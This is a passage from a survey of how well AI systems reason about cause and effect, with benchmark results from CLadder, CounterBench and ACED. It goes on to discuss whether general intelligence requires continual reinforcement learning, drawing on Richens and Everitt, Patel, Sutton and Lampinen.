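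An experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that the conditions in the proofs are stricter than necessary. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its world model. But the agents performed well on average, and in this small environment that was enough to recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

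*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) points out that all these theorems also assume the agent is given a label for the current task or change, while a real agent often has to work out what has changed. This does not weaken the 2024 result, because coping with an unannounced change is at least as hard as coping with an announced one and so requires at least the same knowledge.

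The theorem also implies that no agent can generalise this widely if its training data do not determine the causal model, as the research group Causal Incentives (2024) notes in its slides on the result. For example, no training method could produce a reliable prescribing policy from the previous section's hospital records alone.

### Whether the agent uses the model

An observer may be able to extract a causal model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent never consults one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In the guessing game, an agent could play perfectly by looking up the right guess for every value of p in a table. An observer could calculate the 0.2 from the table, although the table does not contain it.

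Such tables quickly become impractical. If there are 20 yes-or-no variables, and someone might leave each one alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no or reverse it, there are 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion, before any mixing. A causal model could generate the same choices from far less stored information, so an agent with limited memory is more likely to contain something like one. This is a practical argument that the theorems do not prove.

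Evidence that an agent uses a causal model has to come from inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study of a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training. This is much better evidence than behaviour alone because it shows that the predictions depended on the representation.

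The theorems apply to every architecture, so they do not favour causal modules designed by hand over ordinary training. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it cannot do well in all of them without one. Richens and colleagues still see their result as a reason to build explicit world models. Developers of "model-free" agents had hoped to avoid the difficulty of modelling the world, but they cannot avoid it if general agents must learn a model anyway. An explicit model might also make an agent easier to inspect and reduce the data it needs. These are good engineering reasons, but they do not show that engineers must supply the causal tools, as Pearl claimed.

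### Causal parrots

Language models are the hardest case for these arguments because they learn so much from text that other people wrote. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that they recite causal knowledge without understanding causes. For example, a scientist can infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements on mountains, while a language model can pick up the same fact from Wikipedia, where it is a pattern in the words. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the causal assumptions the theorem requires are already written in the data.

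"Causal Parrots" conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the relevant fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. The paper concedes that proving this would be extremely difficult, because someone would have to trace where the causal facts in the training text came from. It instead tests how well models answer causal questions. On 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, GPT-3 scored 45%, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but an earlier version of the paper was already online when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the questions may have been in its training data.

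Another of their results fits the conjecture poorly. They wrote six questions about causal chains of invented concepts called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and GPT-4 answered all six correctly without any worked examples. Because the concepts were invented, it could hardly have memorised the answers. It may well have learned from text how to link one cause to the next, just as a student can learn logic from a textbook. The test was small and each question stated the links, so it shows that GPT-4 could apply a causal rule to new material, but not that it could discover causes.

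A model could also learn from text how to discover causes. Suppose it reads many accounts of people repairing machines by changing one part at a time and checking the result. It could then use the same procedure on a machine that appears in none of them. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that systems can learn such strategies through purely passive training, particularly when the data include explanations, even though they can act only after training ends. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the model gets the strategy from passive data but the facts about the new machine from its own experiments.

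The result casts doubt on Pearl's conclusion even for systems trained only on observations, provided they can act later. The paper acknowledges that active learning can be much more effective, that confounding remains a problem for passive learners, and that its experiments made simplifying assumptions that may not hold in practice.

### Good predictions from an incoherent model

A system can predict well on familiar data without having a coherent model of what produced it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested this on small transformers trained on taxi routes through New York. Two routes that end at the same intersection leave a driver with the same options, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. One transformer, trained on random walks through the streets, scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it covered longer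 continuations.

The researchers also tested Othello models from the 2022 study by replacing a model's chosen move with another legal one. The model trained on computer-generated games then followed the rules almost perfectly, whereas the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Forcing a different move is an intervention, so this was a small test of the kind of robustness in Richens and Everitt's theorem. Neither model had a purpose-built causal module. They differed in their training games, and championship players probably reach a much narrower range of positions than a computer generating legal moves.

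## How well current AI systems reason about cause and effect

By late 2026, the leading language models could usually answer a causal question if someone posed it precisely and supplied the relevant facts or a way to sample them. They were much less reliable when they had to decide what to investigate. The earliest tests contained only precisely posed questions, and the models of the time struggled even with those.

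### The first tests

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released two large collections of causal reasoning questions, Corr2Cause and CLadder. Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and they become correlated when we hold C fixed. If there are no hidden common causes, C must be a collider, an effect of both A and B, so the claim that A causes C follows. If instead A and B were correlated and became independent when we held C fixed, several causal graphs would fit and the claim would not follow.

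*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that all 17 language models tested on Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions, scored close to random guessing. Further training on these questions raised scores greatly. However, *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that performance collapsed on questions unlike the training examples, and *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that even renaming the variables could cause this. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than conventional ones.

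CLadder has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that cover all three of Pearl's levels. Each one describes a causal graph in words and gives some numbers. In an example from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025), talent and effort both affect admission to an elite institution, and the correlation between them among admitted students is −0.66. The model must say whether talent affects how hard these students work, and the correct answer is no. Admission is a collider. An admitted student with little talent must usually have worked hard to get in, so talent and effort are correlated among admitted students even though neither affects the other. Some versions use nonsense words so that a model can't rely on world knowledge.

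In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 70% of the questions in CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark, and 62% of the counterfactual ones. In 2025, Vamosi tested two open reasoning models on the full set. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% and Qwen3 scored 84%. When the two models debated the questions they disagreed on, their scores rose to 87% and 89%.

### What a high CLadder score means

The newest models score above 90% on CLadder, but a system with no causal knowledge might too. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's software. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict the answers from surface features. These included question length, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether words such as "increase" appeared. They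 also applied this method to CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with a similar design.

| System | CLadder | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 95% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 94% | 52% |
| Random forest trained on CLadder | 87% | 79% |

The question about talent and effort can be answered correctly from surface features alone. CLadder's software gives every collider question the answer "no", or "yes" if the wording is "does *not* affect", regardless of the graph or the correlation. The random forest got all of these questions right.

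Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a causal reasoner should need. Removing the description of the causal graph and the background conditions lowered five leading models' accuracy by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

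Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many CLadder questions give two conditional probabilities and ask whether an intervention would make the outcome more likely. A model that assumes there is no confounding can answer by comparing the two numbers, so its success without the causal graph does not show that it would be unable to use one. The models also made mistakes on the collider questions, which have the easiest pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% of them right even when it reasoned first. Reasoning first raised GPT-5.5's score on them from 57% to 95%, which suggests that it was working something out as well as recalling patterns.

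The CounterBench scores are harder to interpret. The prompt required a one-word answer, but models that could reason before answering did no better. Several generations of progress made no difference, which is odd, and the questions or the prompt may be partly responsible. Until someone explains the gap between CLadder and CounterBench scores, though, a high CLadder score is poor evidence of a general skill.

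Zhao and colleagues report that models from several developers judged causes accurately in passages of a few sentences, but much less accurately when an event in a long text had several causes of different strengths. GPT models have tended to identify causes where there were none, whereas Qwen models have sometimes failed to infer a cause that the text supported.

### Noticing a problem without a hint

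*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the CLadder benchmark tests only whether a model can carry out an inference, because it supplies the causal graph and the numbers. An analyst with a real data set must first notice what could make an inference wrong.

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models reason about cause and effect, using 75 questions about common statistical traps. The title refers to a correlation produced by hot weather, which increases both ice cream sales and drownings. The test has 15 core questions based on data simulated from known causal models, and each question comes in five versions with progressively fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

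OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the ten models, scoring 61% of the available marks on the easiest versions and 18% on the hardest. When it could write and run code to analyse the data, it scored 57% on the easiest and 33% on the hardest. Code helped most with confounding, where the model's score rose from 41% to 62%, but it still scored below 20% on counterfactual questions.

Du and colleagues also gave three models identical data about a drink under two names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged "HealthPlus" beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful regardless of what the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers did not depend on the name, but it judged the drink beneficial every time, even when the data showed harm. All these models date from May 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to what models could do at the end of 2026.

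Two more recent benchmarks are closer to scientific practice. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws on 744 peer-reviewed studies of policy interventions. A model has to reason about how to study a policy's effect and which assumptions would justify a causal conclusion, without being given a causal graph. The leading models of March 2026 struggled, but STRIDES, a system in which several models work together, did significantly better than single reasoning models. *CauSciBench* (2026) tests whether language models can automate causal inference in real scientific research, but it usually provides the evidence at the start. Neither benchmark lets a model run an experiment and change its plan based on the result.

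### Open what-if questions

Most counterfactual questions that people ask do not come with a complete causal model. "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" has many reasonable answers, so a test can't compare an AI system's answer with a single correct one. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions from sources including *xkcd*'s What If and alternate history forums, and graded the explanations instead of the conclusions.

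GPT-5.4 graded each answer in two ways. It broke the answer into a graph of claims and calculated the share of causal links that the text supported. It then marked the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 came last with 52.0.

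Unsupported causal steps were the most common fault in every model's weak answers. For example, an answer might claim that a world without smartphones would have stronger local newspapers without explaining why. Models also lapsed into reasoning about the real world instead of the hypothetical one, in 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'. GPT-5.5's causal links were better supported in science and engineering (73%) than in history and society (57%), where more depends on how people and institutions would respond.

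Human graders mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders. But the scores measure how completely an answer spells out its reasoning, so a knowledgeable person who skipped obvious steps would also lose marks. Wang and colleagues warn that the test does not establish whether the claims are true of the real world.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, test models without needing to know the correct answer. Their method, double counterfactual consistency, has a model answer a question, answer it again after a change, and answer it a third time after undoing the change. Suppose a baker fills three trays with 12 rolls each, and the question is how many rolls there are. The model should answer 36, then 30 if each tray holds 10, and 36 again when the trays go back to 12. The first and last answers should match even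 if the model's arithmetic is wrong, so the test measures consistency separately from accuracy.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were more accurate than consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised some of the problems. On short computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate. However, a model that ignored both changes and repeated its first answer would pass the test perfectly. The researchers also tested only small open models, the largest of which was Microsoft's Phi-4, so their results do not show how leading models would perform.

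### Training on causal simulators

Causal reasoning is hard to train directly because real data rarely include the correct answer to a causal question. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses simulators to supply the answers. GPT-5 wrote structural causal models as Python programs with meaningless four-letter variable names, adding one variable at a time up to ten. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual.

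A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, then attempted tens of thousands of questions, starting with two-variable systems and moving to larger ones. The simulator checked each attempt, and the researchers trained the model further on its own correct solutions. This resembles a simple form of reinforcement learning because the model learns only from its successful attempts, but the update is ordinary training on examples.

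| Model | New systems with nonsense names | Medical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 15% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 45% | 61% |

Some of the gains transferred to unfamiliar problems. The trained model improved on medical systems, which it had not seen in training, whether they were described in code or in plain English. It also improved on problems that other researchers had built from school mathematics and from three small published causal networks. Training on code improved performance on English descriptions more than training on English descriptions did. A 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from simulators it had written itself as from simulators written by GPT-5.

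But the benefit was smaller on medical systems, and Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger and newer model, did better on them without any causal training, so general improvements in training may matter more than this kind of causal training. The questions also supply the complete causal model, so the training teaches a model to trace the consequences of known rules, not to discover the rules. An agent that can run code could often get the same answers by running the program.

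Other training results are weaker evidence of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on 4,000 CLadder questions, and their CounterBench scores rose from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. But the random forest reached 79% after similar training, so the models may have learned surface patterns that the two tests share. Lin and colleagues used their consistency check to improve accuracy on altered problems without further training. A model tried again until its first and last answers agreed, which took four attempts on average. They also used the check as a reward in reinforcement learning, but had to stop training early because a model could learn to repeat its first answer.

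### Diagnosing a hidden system

The most demanding recent test is *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which lets an agent choose its own experiments. The output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix.

Each system runs on a hidden structural causal model with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls act on the cause of the problem, while others only relieve the symptoms, do harm or have no effect. The names and units are realistic, but the benchmark assigns the controls' roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal which control matters. An agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also write code to analyse the results.

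In one greenhouse, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day when the best rate is nearly 26. The shortfall damages leaves and lowers yield through several hidden steps. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are also correlated with yield, but only because all three depend on when the crop was planted. An agent that relied on those correlations would adjust the wrong variable. Setting irrigation to the best rate raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

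The benchmark scores a recommended fix by simulating it and calculating

benefit = (result with the fix − result with no change) / (result with the best fix − result with no change)

A fix passes if its benefit is at least 0.9. If the greenhouse's best possible yield is 1,040 grams, the fix must bring the yield to at least 1,005 grams. The agent must also explain the problem by naming a signal that tracks the hidden cause, listing the misleading correlations, and stating the direction of each important control's effect. The benchmark accepts an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

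GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4%. The top three figures are averages over three runs, and individual runs varied a lot. Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% on the same 54 systems.

The same kind of model does far better when told what to compare. In a companion set of questions, the agent is asked, for example, whether changing one named variable affects another. It still has to request and interpret the data, but it doesn't have to work out what to ask. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly with at least one of the agent designs Chen and colleagues tried. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the nine, although it almost never repaired a failing system. Astra reached 94% when it could run code, but only 62% with a design that split planning and analysis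 into separate stages.

How often the models repaired a system also depended heavily on what was wrong with it. The table shows the share of systems each model fixed, whether or not it explained the problem correctly.

| What makes the system hard to fix | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported result but not the true one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
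| A control works only within a range of doses | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| A confounder makes a mere correlate look like a cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| The available records are a biased selection | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
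| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Astra and Sol each had 18 attempts per row, so 6% is one success. Opus had 60. Systems of the last type also have a second, unrelated cause, so they require two fixes. In three of these systems, Opus identified exactly which subgroup to treat but did not fix the other cause.

A simple procedure without a language model did almost as well as the best agent. It takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose. With the same 15 experiments, it fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for Astra. On the full set of 540 systems, it fixed 53%, compared with 36.5% for Opus. The procedure uses correlations only to choose what to test, and experiments to establish what works. It never fixed a system with two independent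 causes or a hidden subgroup, and it could not explain the mechanism well.

Chen and colleagues compare the agents with automatic procedures, not human engineers, so ACED does not show how far the models fall short of people. An engineer normally has useful knowledge of the equipment, but the random roles take that knowledge away. The systems also don't change over time, and the instruments measure without error.

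### Reasoning, search or record-keeping

Agents could fail at ACED because they misunderstand causes, search badly among the possible fixes, or lose track of what they have learned. Chen and colleagues checked every experiment against the hidden model to see how far each investigation got. These results are from each model's first run.

| Share of investigations in which the agent | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
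|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Tried a fix that worked | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a fix that worked | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the mechanism | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered and moved it in the right direction. They fell short mostly after that, usually because they did not find the right dose or a second control that the fix required. They seem to struggle more with search than with telling correlation from causation.

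Opus more often failed earlier. In about 40% of systems, it never tested an important control by itself, and an experiment that changes several controls at once can't show which one mattered. It also more often failed to identify which direction of change would help, perhaps because confounded or selected records can suggest the wrong one. These are closer to failures of causal reasoning. But more experiments helped Opus too. The benchmark accepted its answers in 17% of systems with 15 experiments and 30% with 30.

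Record-keeping accounts for part of the gap. At each turn an agent normally sees only its latest result and its own notes, although it can analyse earlier data with code. When Chen and colleagues showed agents the full history, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%. Opus fixed 52% of systems, up from 39%, but hardly improved at explaining them, and Sol did not improve at all. Each comparison used a single run, a serious limitation because Sol's score can change by 20 points between identical runs.

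With the full history, Astra fixed 65% of the systems, compared with 51% for the correlation procedure. This comparison is fairer because the procedure also kept all its data, and it suggests that Astra's near-tie was partly due to poor notes. Developers can supply a longer history without changing how a model reasons.

Better notes are unlikely to solve the problem of two independent causes. Astra fixed most of the systems in which two controls had to work together, so it can handle two controls. When the causes are independent, the agent may stop after fixing one because that already brings a partial improvement. A mechanic who replaces a worn spark plug and hears the engine run better might overlook a blocked fuel line in the same way. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that separating failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search would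 require further controlled experiments.

As of October 2026, leading models could reliably make a comparison that someone else had specified and recognise a good result. Across all 12 models, agents that tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. The leading models could not reliably find several causes at once, tailor a treatment to a hidden subgroup, or explain why a fix worked. Only 55% of working fixes came with a correct causal explanation. An agent can therefore repair a system without understanding it well enough to predict what would happen if the system changed. Under Richens and Everitt's theorem, a robust agent must have that kind of understanding.

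## Continual reinforcement learning and the case that general intelligence needs it

ACED's simulated greenhouse never changes, so an agent can stop learning about irrigation rates once it has found the best one. In a real greenhouse, pumps wear out, growers switch varieties and summers get hotter, so this year's best rate may be a poor one next year. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

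### When an agent has stopped learning

To make this exact, Abel and colleagues start with a set of fixed strategies, called a basis. For a neural network, the basis might contain one strategy for each possible setting of the weights. At each step, the agent applies a learning rule to everything it has done and observed so far to pick its next strategy from the basis. The agent stops learning if, after some possible course of events, it acts like one strategy from the basis forever. A continual learning agent never does this under any course of events.

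Now take an environment e, a measure of performance v such as average reward, and the set Λ of agents that a designer could build. The best agents are

Λ* = arg max v(λ, e) over all λ in Λ

and the problem is continual if no agent in Λ* ever settles on a strategy in the basis. Checkers fails this test. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that a program has already solved the game, so further learning cannot raise its win rate.

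A small calculation shows what stopping can cost. Suppose an agent estimates how much a choice pays and corrects the estimate after each reward:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

If the step size is 1/n at the nth reward, the estimate is the average of all rewards so far. If the choice gives a reward of 1 for 1,000 steps and then 0 for 100 steps, this average is still 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. A learner with a constant step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of its old estimate at each step, so after the same 100 zeros its estimate is about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or almost 0. If another choice always gave a reward of 0.5, the constant-step learner would switch to it after seven zeros, while a learner using the running average would need about a thousand.

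The constant step size gives a less accurate estimate when the reward distribution doesn't change. If the reward is a fair coin flip worth 0 or 1, the running average is typically within 0.016 of the true value after 1,000 flips, while the constant-step estimate keeps fluctuating by about 0.11. Which learner is better therefore depends on the environment.

Abel and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a maze. At every step, the walls and rewards had a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching to another of ten layouts, and the agent saw only its own position. Over 250 runs, an agent with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward on average than one whose step size shrank to zero.

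Whether an agent has stopped also depends on the choice of basis. For example, a language model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour as its context fills up. If the basis contains every setting of the weights, the model settled on one of them when training ended. If the basis contains only fixed responses to the latest message, the same model may switch between them indefinitely and count as a continual learner. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem stops being one under some other basis. They reply that any definition of learning needs a reference point, and that in practice hardware and training methods limit the choice. That is a fair answer for an engineer who has already picked a network, but it means we cannot use the definition to decide whether AGI's *weights* must change.

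### Other ways to cope with change

Several techniques resemble continual reinforcement learning. The table compares what each would mean for a delivery robot.

| Technique | What the robot does | What changes after release |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task training | Practises in fifty cities before release | Nothing |
| Meta-learning | Practises getting to know unfamiliar cities quickly | Its internal picture of the current city |
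| Periodic retraining | Returns to the factory when deliveries slow down | Its weights, when engineers decide |
| Stored notes | Rereads a list of closed bridges every morning | The list |
| In-context learning | Avoids a bridge that it found closed an hour ago | The record in its context window |
| Continual reinforcement learning | Keeps improving its routes and its riding from delivery times | Whatever its learning rule adjusts, without end |

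The boundaries are not sharp. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, but object that people usually decide when and how to retrain, so the agent cannot act on its own evidence that it is getting worse. They also accept that in-context learning could in principle be continual, but consider it an open question whether a finite context window leaves room for exploration and credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a reward).

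### The big world hypothesis

One argument that AGI needs continual reinforcement learning is that if the world is far larger than any agent, no fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) will work forever. Another is that people learn much of what a job requires only by doing it, and current AI systems do not keep what they learn that way.

Khurram Javed, a former student of the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, calls the claim about size the big world hypothesis. According to the summary of his talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy and has to approximate it. An approximation that works in one place may not work in another, so the agent must keep learning even if the world doesn't change.

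In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic training data "a big mistake" because any simulator is much simpler than the world. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He objects to the phrase "continual learning" because, to him, "all learning is continual".

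Behdin and colleagues add that the world changes after an agent's release. Customers, prices, laws and the goals people set all change. An agent's own actions change things too, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The agent will also meet situations nobody foresaw.

Some companies already use continual reinforcement learning in narrow systems. In 2021 the ride-hailing firm Lyft began matching drivers with passengers using a system that keeps learning from the results. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system raised revenue by more than $30 million a year. The code-completion tool Cursor Tab learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, with a new round of training every 1.5 to 2 hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. These figures do not separate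 the benefit of continuing to learn from the benefit of having learned from real users at all.

The hypothesis implies only that a fixed policy falls short of the best possible performance. This does not establish that AGI needs continual learning, because no common definition of AGI requires optimal performance, and human accountants are far from optimal too. The argument would also have to show that a system without continual learning would fall below *human* performance, which depends on how long the system goes without learning. An accountant who stopped learning last month would barely differ from her colleagues, though one who had learned nothing since 1990 would be of little use today.

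### Knowledge that exists only on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the argument about jobs widely known. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending probably more than a hundred hours on language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what worked with his audience, but the models did not improve.

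Patel compares this to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. If each student instead got one attempt and then wrote notes for the next student, who had never played, Patel thinks no notes, however refined, would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. He repeated the comparison in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, to criticise AI systems that can carry only written files from one session to the next.

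The comparison suits physical skills better than office work. An experienced editor who joined the podcast could learn a lot from a predecessor's notes on the host's preferences, and a language model is more like that editor than like a beginner. Patel accepts that notes work better in software engineering, which is mostly text. But even there, he found that the coding agent Claude Code often undid improvements he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reasons for them.

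In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Patel had done only a small part of the possible work on such tools. Mowshowitz called the loss of Patel's style preferences between sessions a "Skill Issue", meaning that a better-built tool would have kept them. This objection weakens Patel's evidence, which comes from one user and the models of mid-2025, more than it weakens the claim that some knowledge is available only on the job.

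Patel gave a better argument for that claim in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). AI developers are betting that reinforcement learning on millions of tasks with checkable answers will produce a general problem-solver. Patel argues that such training works well only when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical simulations. This is possible for adding a missing software feature, but much harder for using an online checkout, because a shop will block a thousand bots. It is impossible for founding a company or winning an election, because the result may take years and nobody can rerun events with one action changed to see which one mattered. An agent must learn such skills from a few unrepeatable attempts, and today's models need far too much training data to do that.

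However, a model that needs enormous amounts of data in training might still learn quickly once it is in use. Patel acknowledges this objection, noting that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so how well the model learns within a session matters most. He calls it an open empirical question whether training on simulated tasks would make a model learn well enough within a session to build a business.

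In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the related prediction that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. But they also credit language models trained on human data with "a sweeping level of generality". Their prediction is therefore mostly about how AI will surpass people, and does not imply that a system must learn from its own experience to match the breadth of human ability.

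### Whether long contexts and notes can replace it

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disputes that the failure to retain experience is a serious obstacle. In his 2025 reply, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he counts existing systems as AGI and argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for AI's current path. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes his view that developers need only keep scaling their systems to get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

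The objection is strongest when quantified. Patel notes that employers often say a new employee takes six months or more to become worth their cost, and asks what would happen if those six months fitted into a context window. An employee who read and heard 20,000 relevant words on each of 125 working days would take in 2.5 million words, or about 3.3 million tokens. According to Transformer, several companies already offered windows of one to two million tokens in early 2026. Six months of text is therefore not far beyond those limits, although video would take up much more space.

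A model can use material poorly even when it all fits in the context window. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that performance may degrade when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Patel also doubts that a store can scale if it grows with every user and every day. He argues that people compress what they learn and that this helps them to generalise, whereas a context window keeps the original text in full.

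The AI researcher Steven Byrnes goes further in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He says it is impossible for a model with frozen weights, using only its temporary internal activity, to imitate how a learner changes its weights over millions of steps of reinforcement learning. That may be right for skills that need millions of steps. But a model doing a job only has to match the resulting behaviour, and it may need far fewer steps if it already knows most of what the job requires.

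An agent can also remember more without becoming more competent. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) argue that continual learning is fundamentally about becoming more competent as the world changes, and criticise their field for treating it mainly as managing context and preventing forgetting. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, gives the example of a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts. She learns the next one faster, and it may improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Lampinen considers such cumulative learning the weakest point of current language models. They can often learn a new task well in context, but researchers have no universal method for carrying that learning into later contexts.

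Lampinen thinks that combining notes, retrieval of past documents and occasional updates to the weights might be enough. The obstacles may be cost and engineering rather than a missing idea. But he also allows that something more fundamental may have to change, because AI systems, unlike brains, have a hard boundary between the current context and long-term learning.

### Frequent retraining

If a developer retrained a model every night on the previous day's work, the model and the training software together would never stop learning. Cursor Tab already works much like this, on a two-hour cycle. Whether such a system counts as continual reinforcement learning depends on whether the retraining is considered part of the agent, though the distinction would matter little to an employer.

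Nightly retraining of one shared model is less suited to what an employee learns about a single client, because that information may be confidential. The developer could keep a separate set of weights for each client, but Patel points out that AI hardware is efficient only when thousands of requests use the same weights at once. He estimates that a single user with personal weights might cost a hundred times as much to serve. Even that might not rule the method out, because a service that costs $1 an hour would then cost $100, which is within the limit that LEAP's definition of AGI sets for replacing an accountant on $60 an hour.

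Constant updating would also make AI systems harder to test for safety. Developers can examine a fixed model thoroughly before release, but the results may not hold for a model that changes every day. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. Behdin and colleagues answer that fixed policies are risky too, because they degrade as the world changes. These risks affect whether continual learning is desirable, but they are not evidence about whether general intelligence needs it.

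### Transformative without continual learning

Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform society even if they stayed at roughly their early-2026 level and never gained continual learning. Lampinen writes that continual learning is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but language models have still produced new insights in mathematics.

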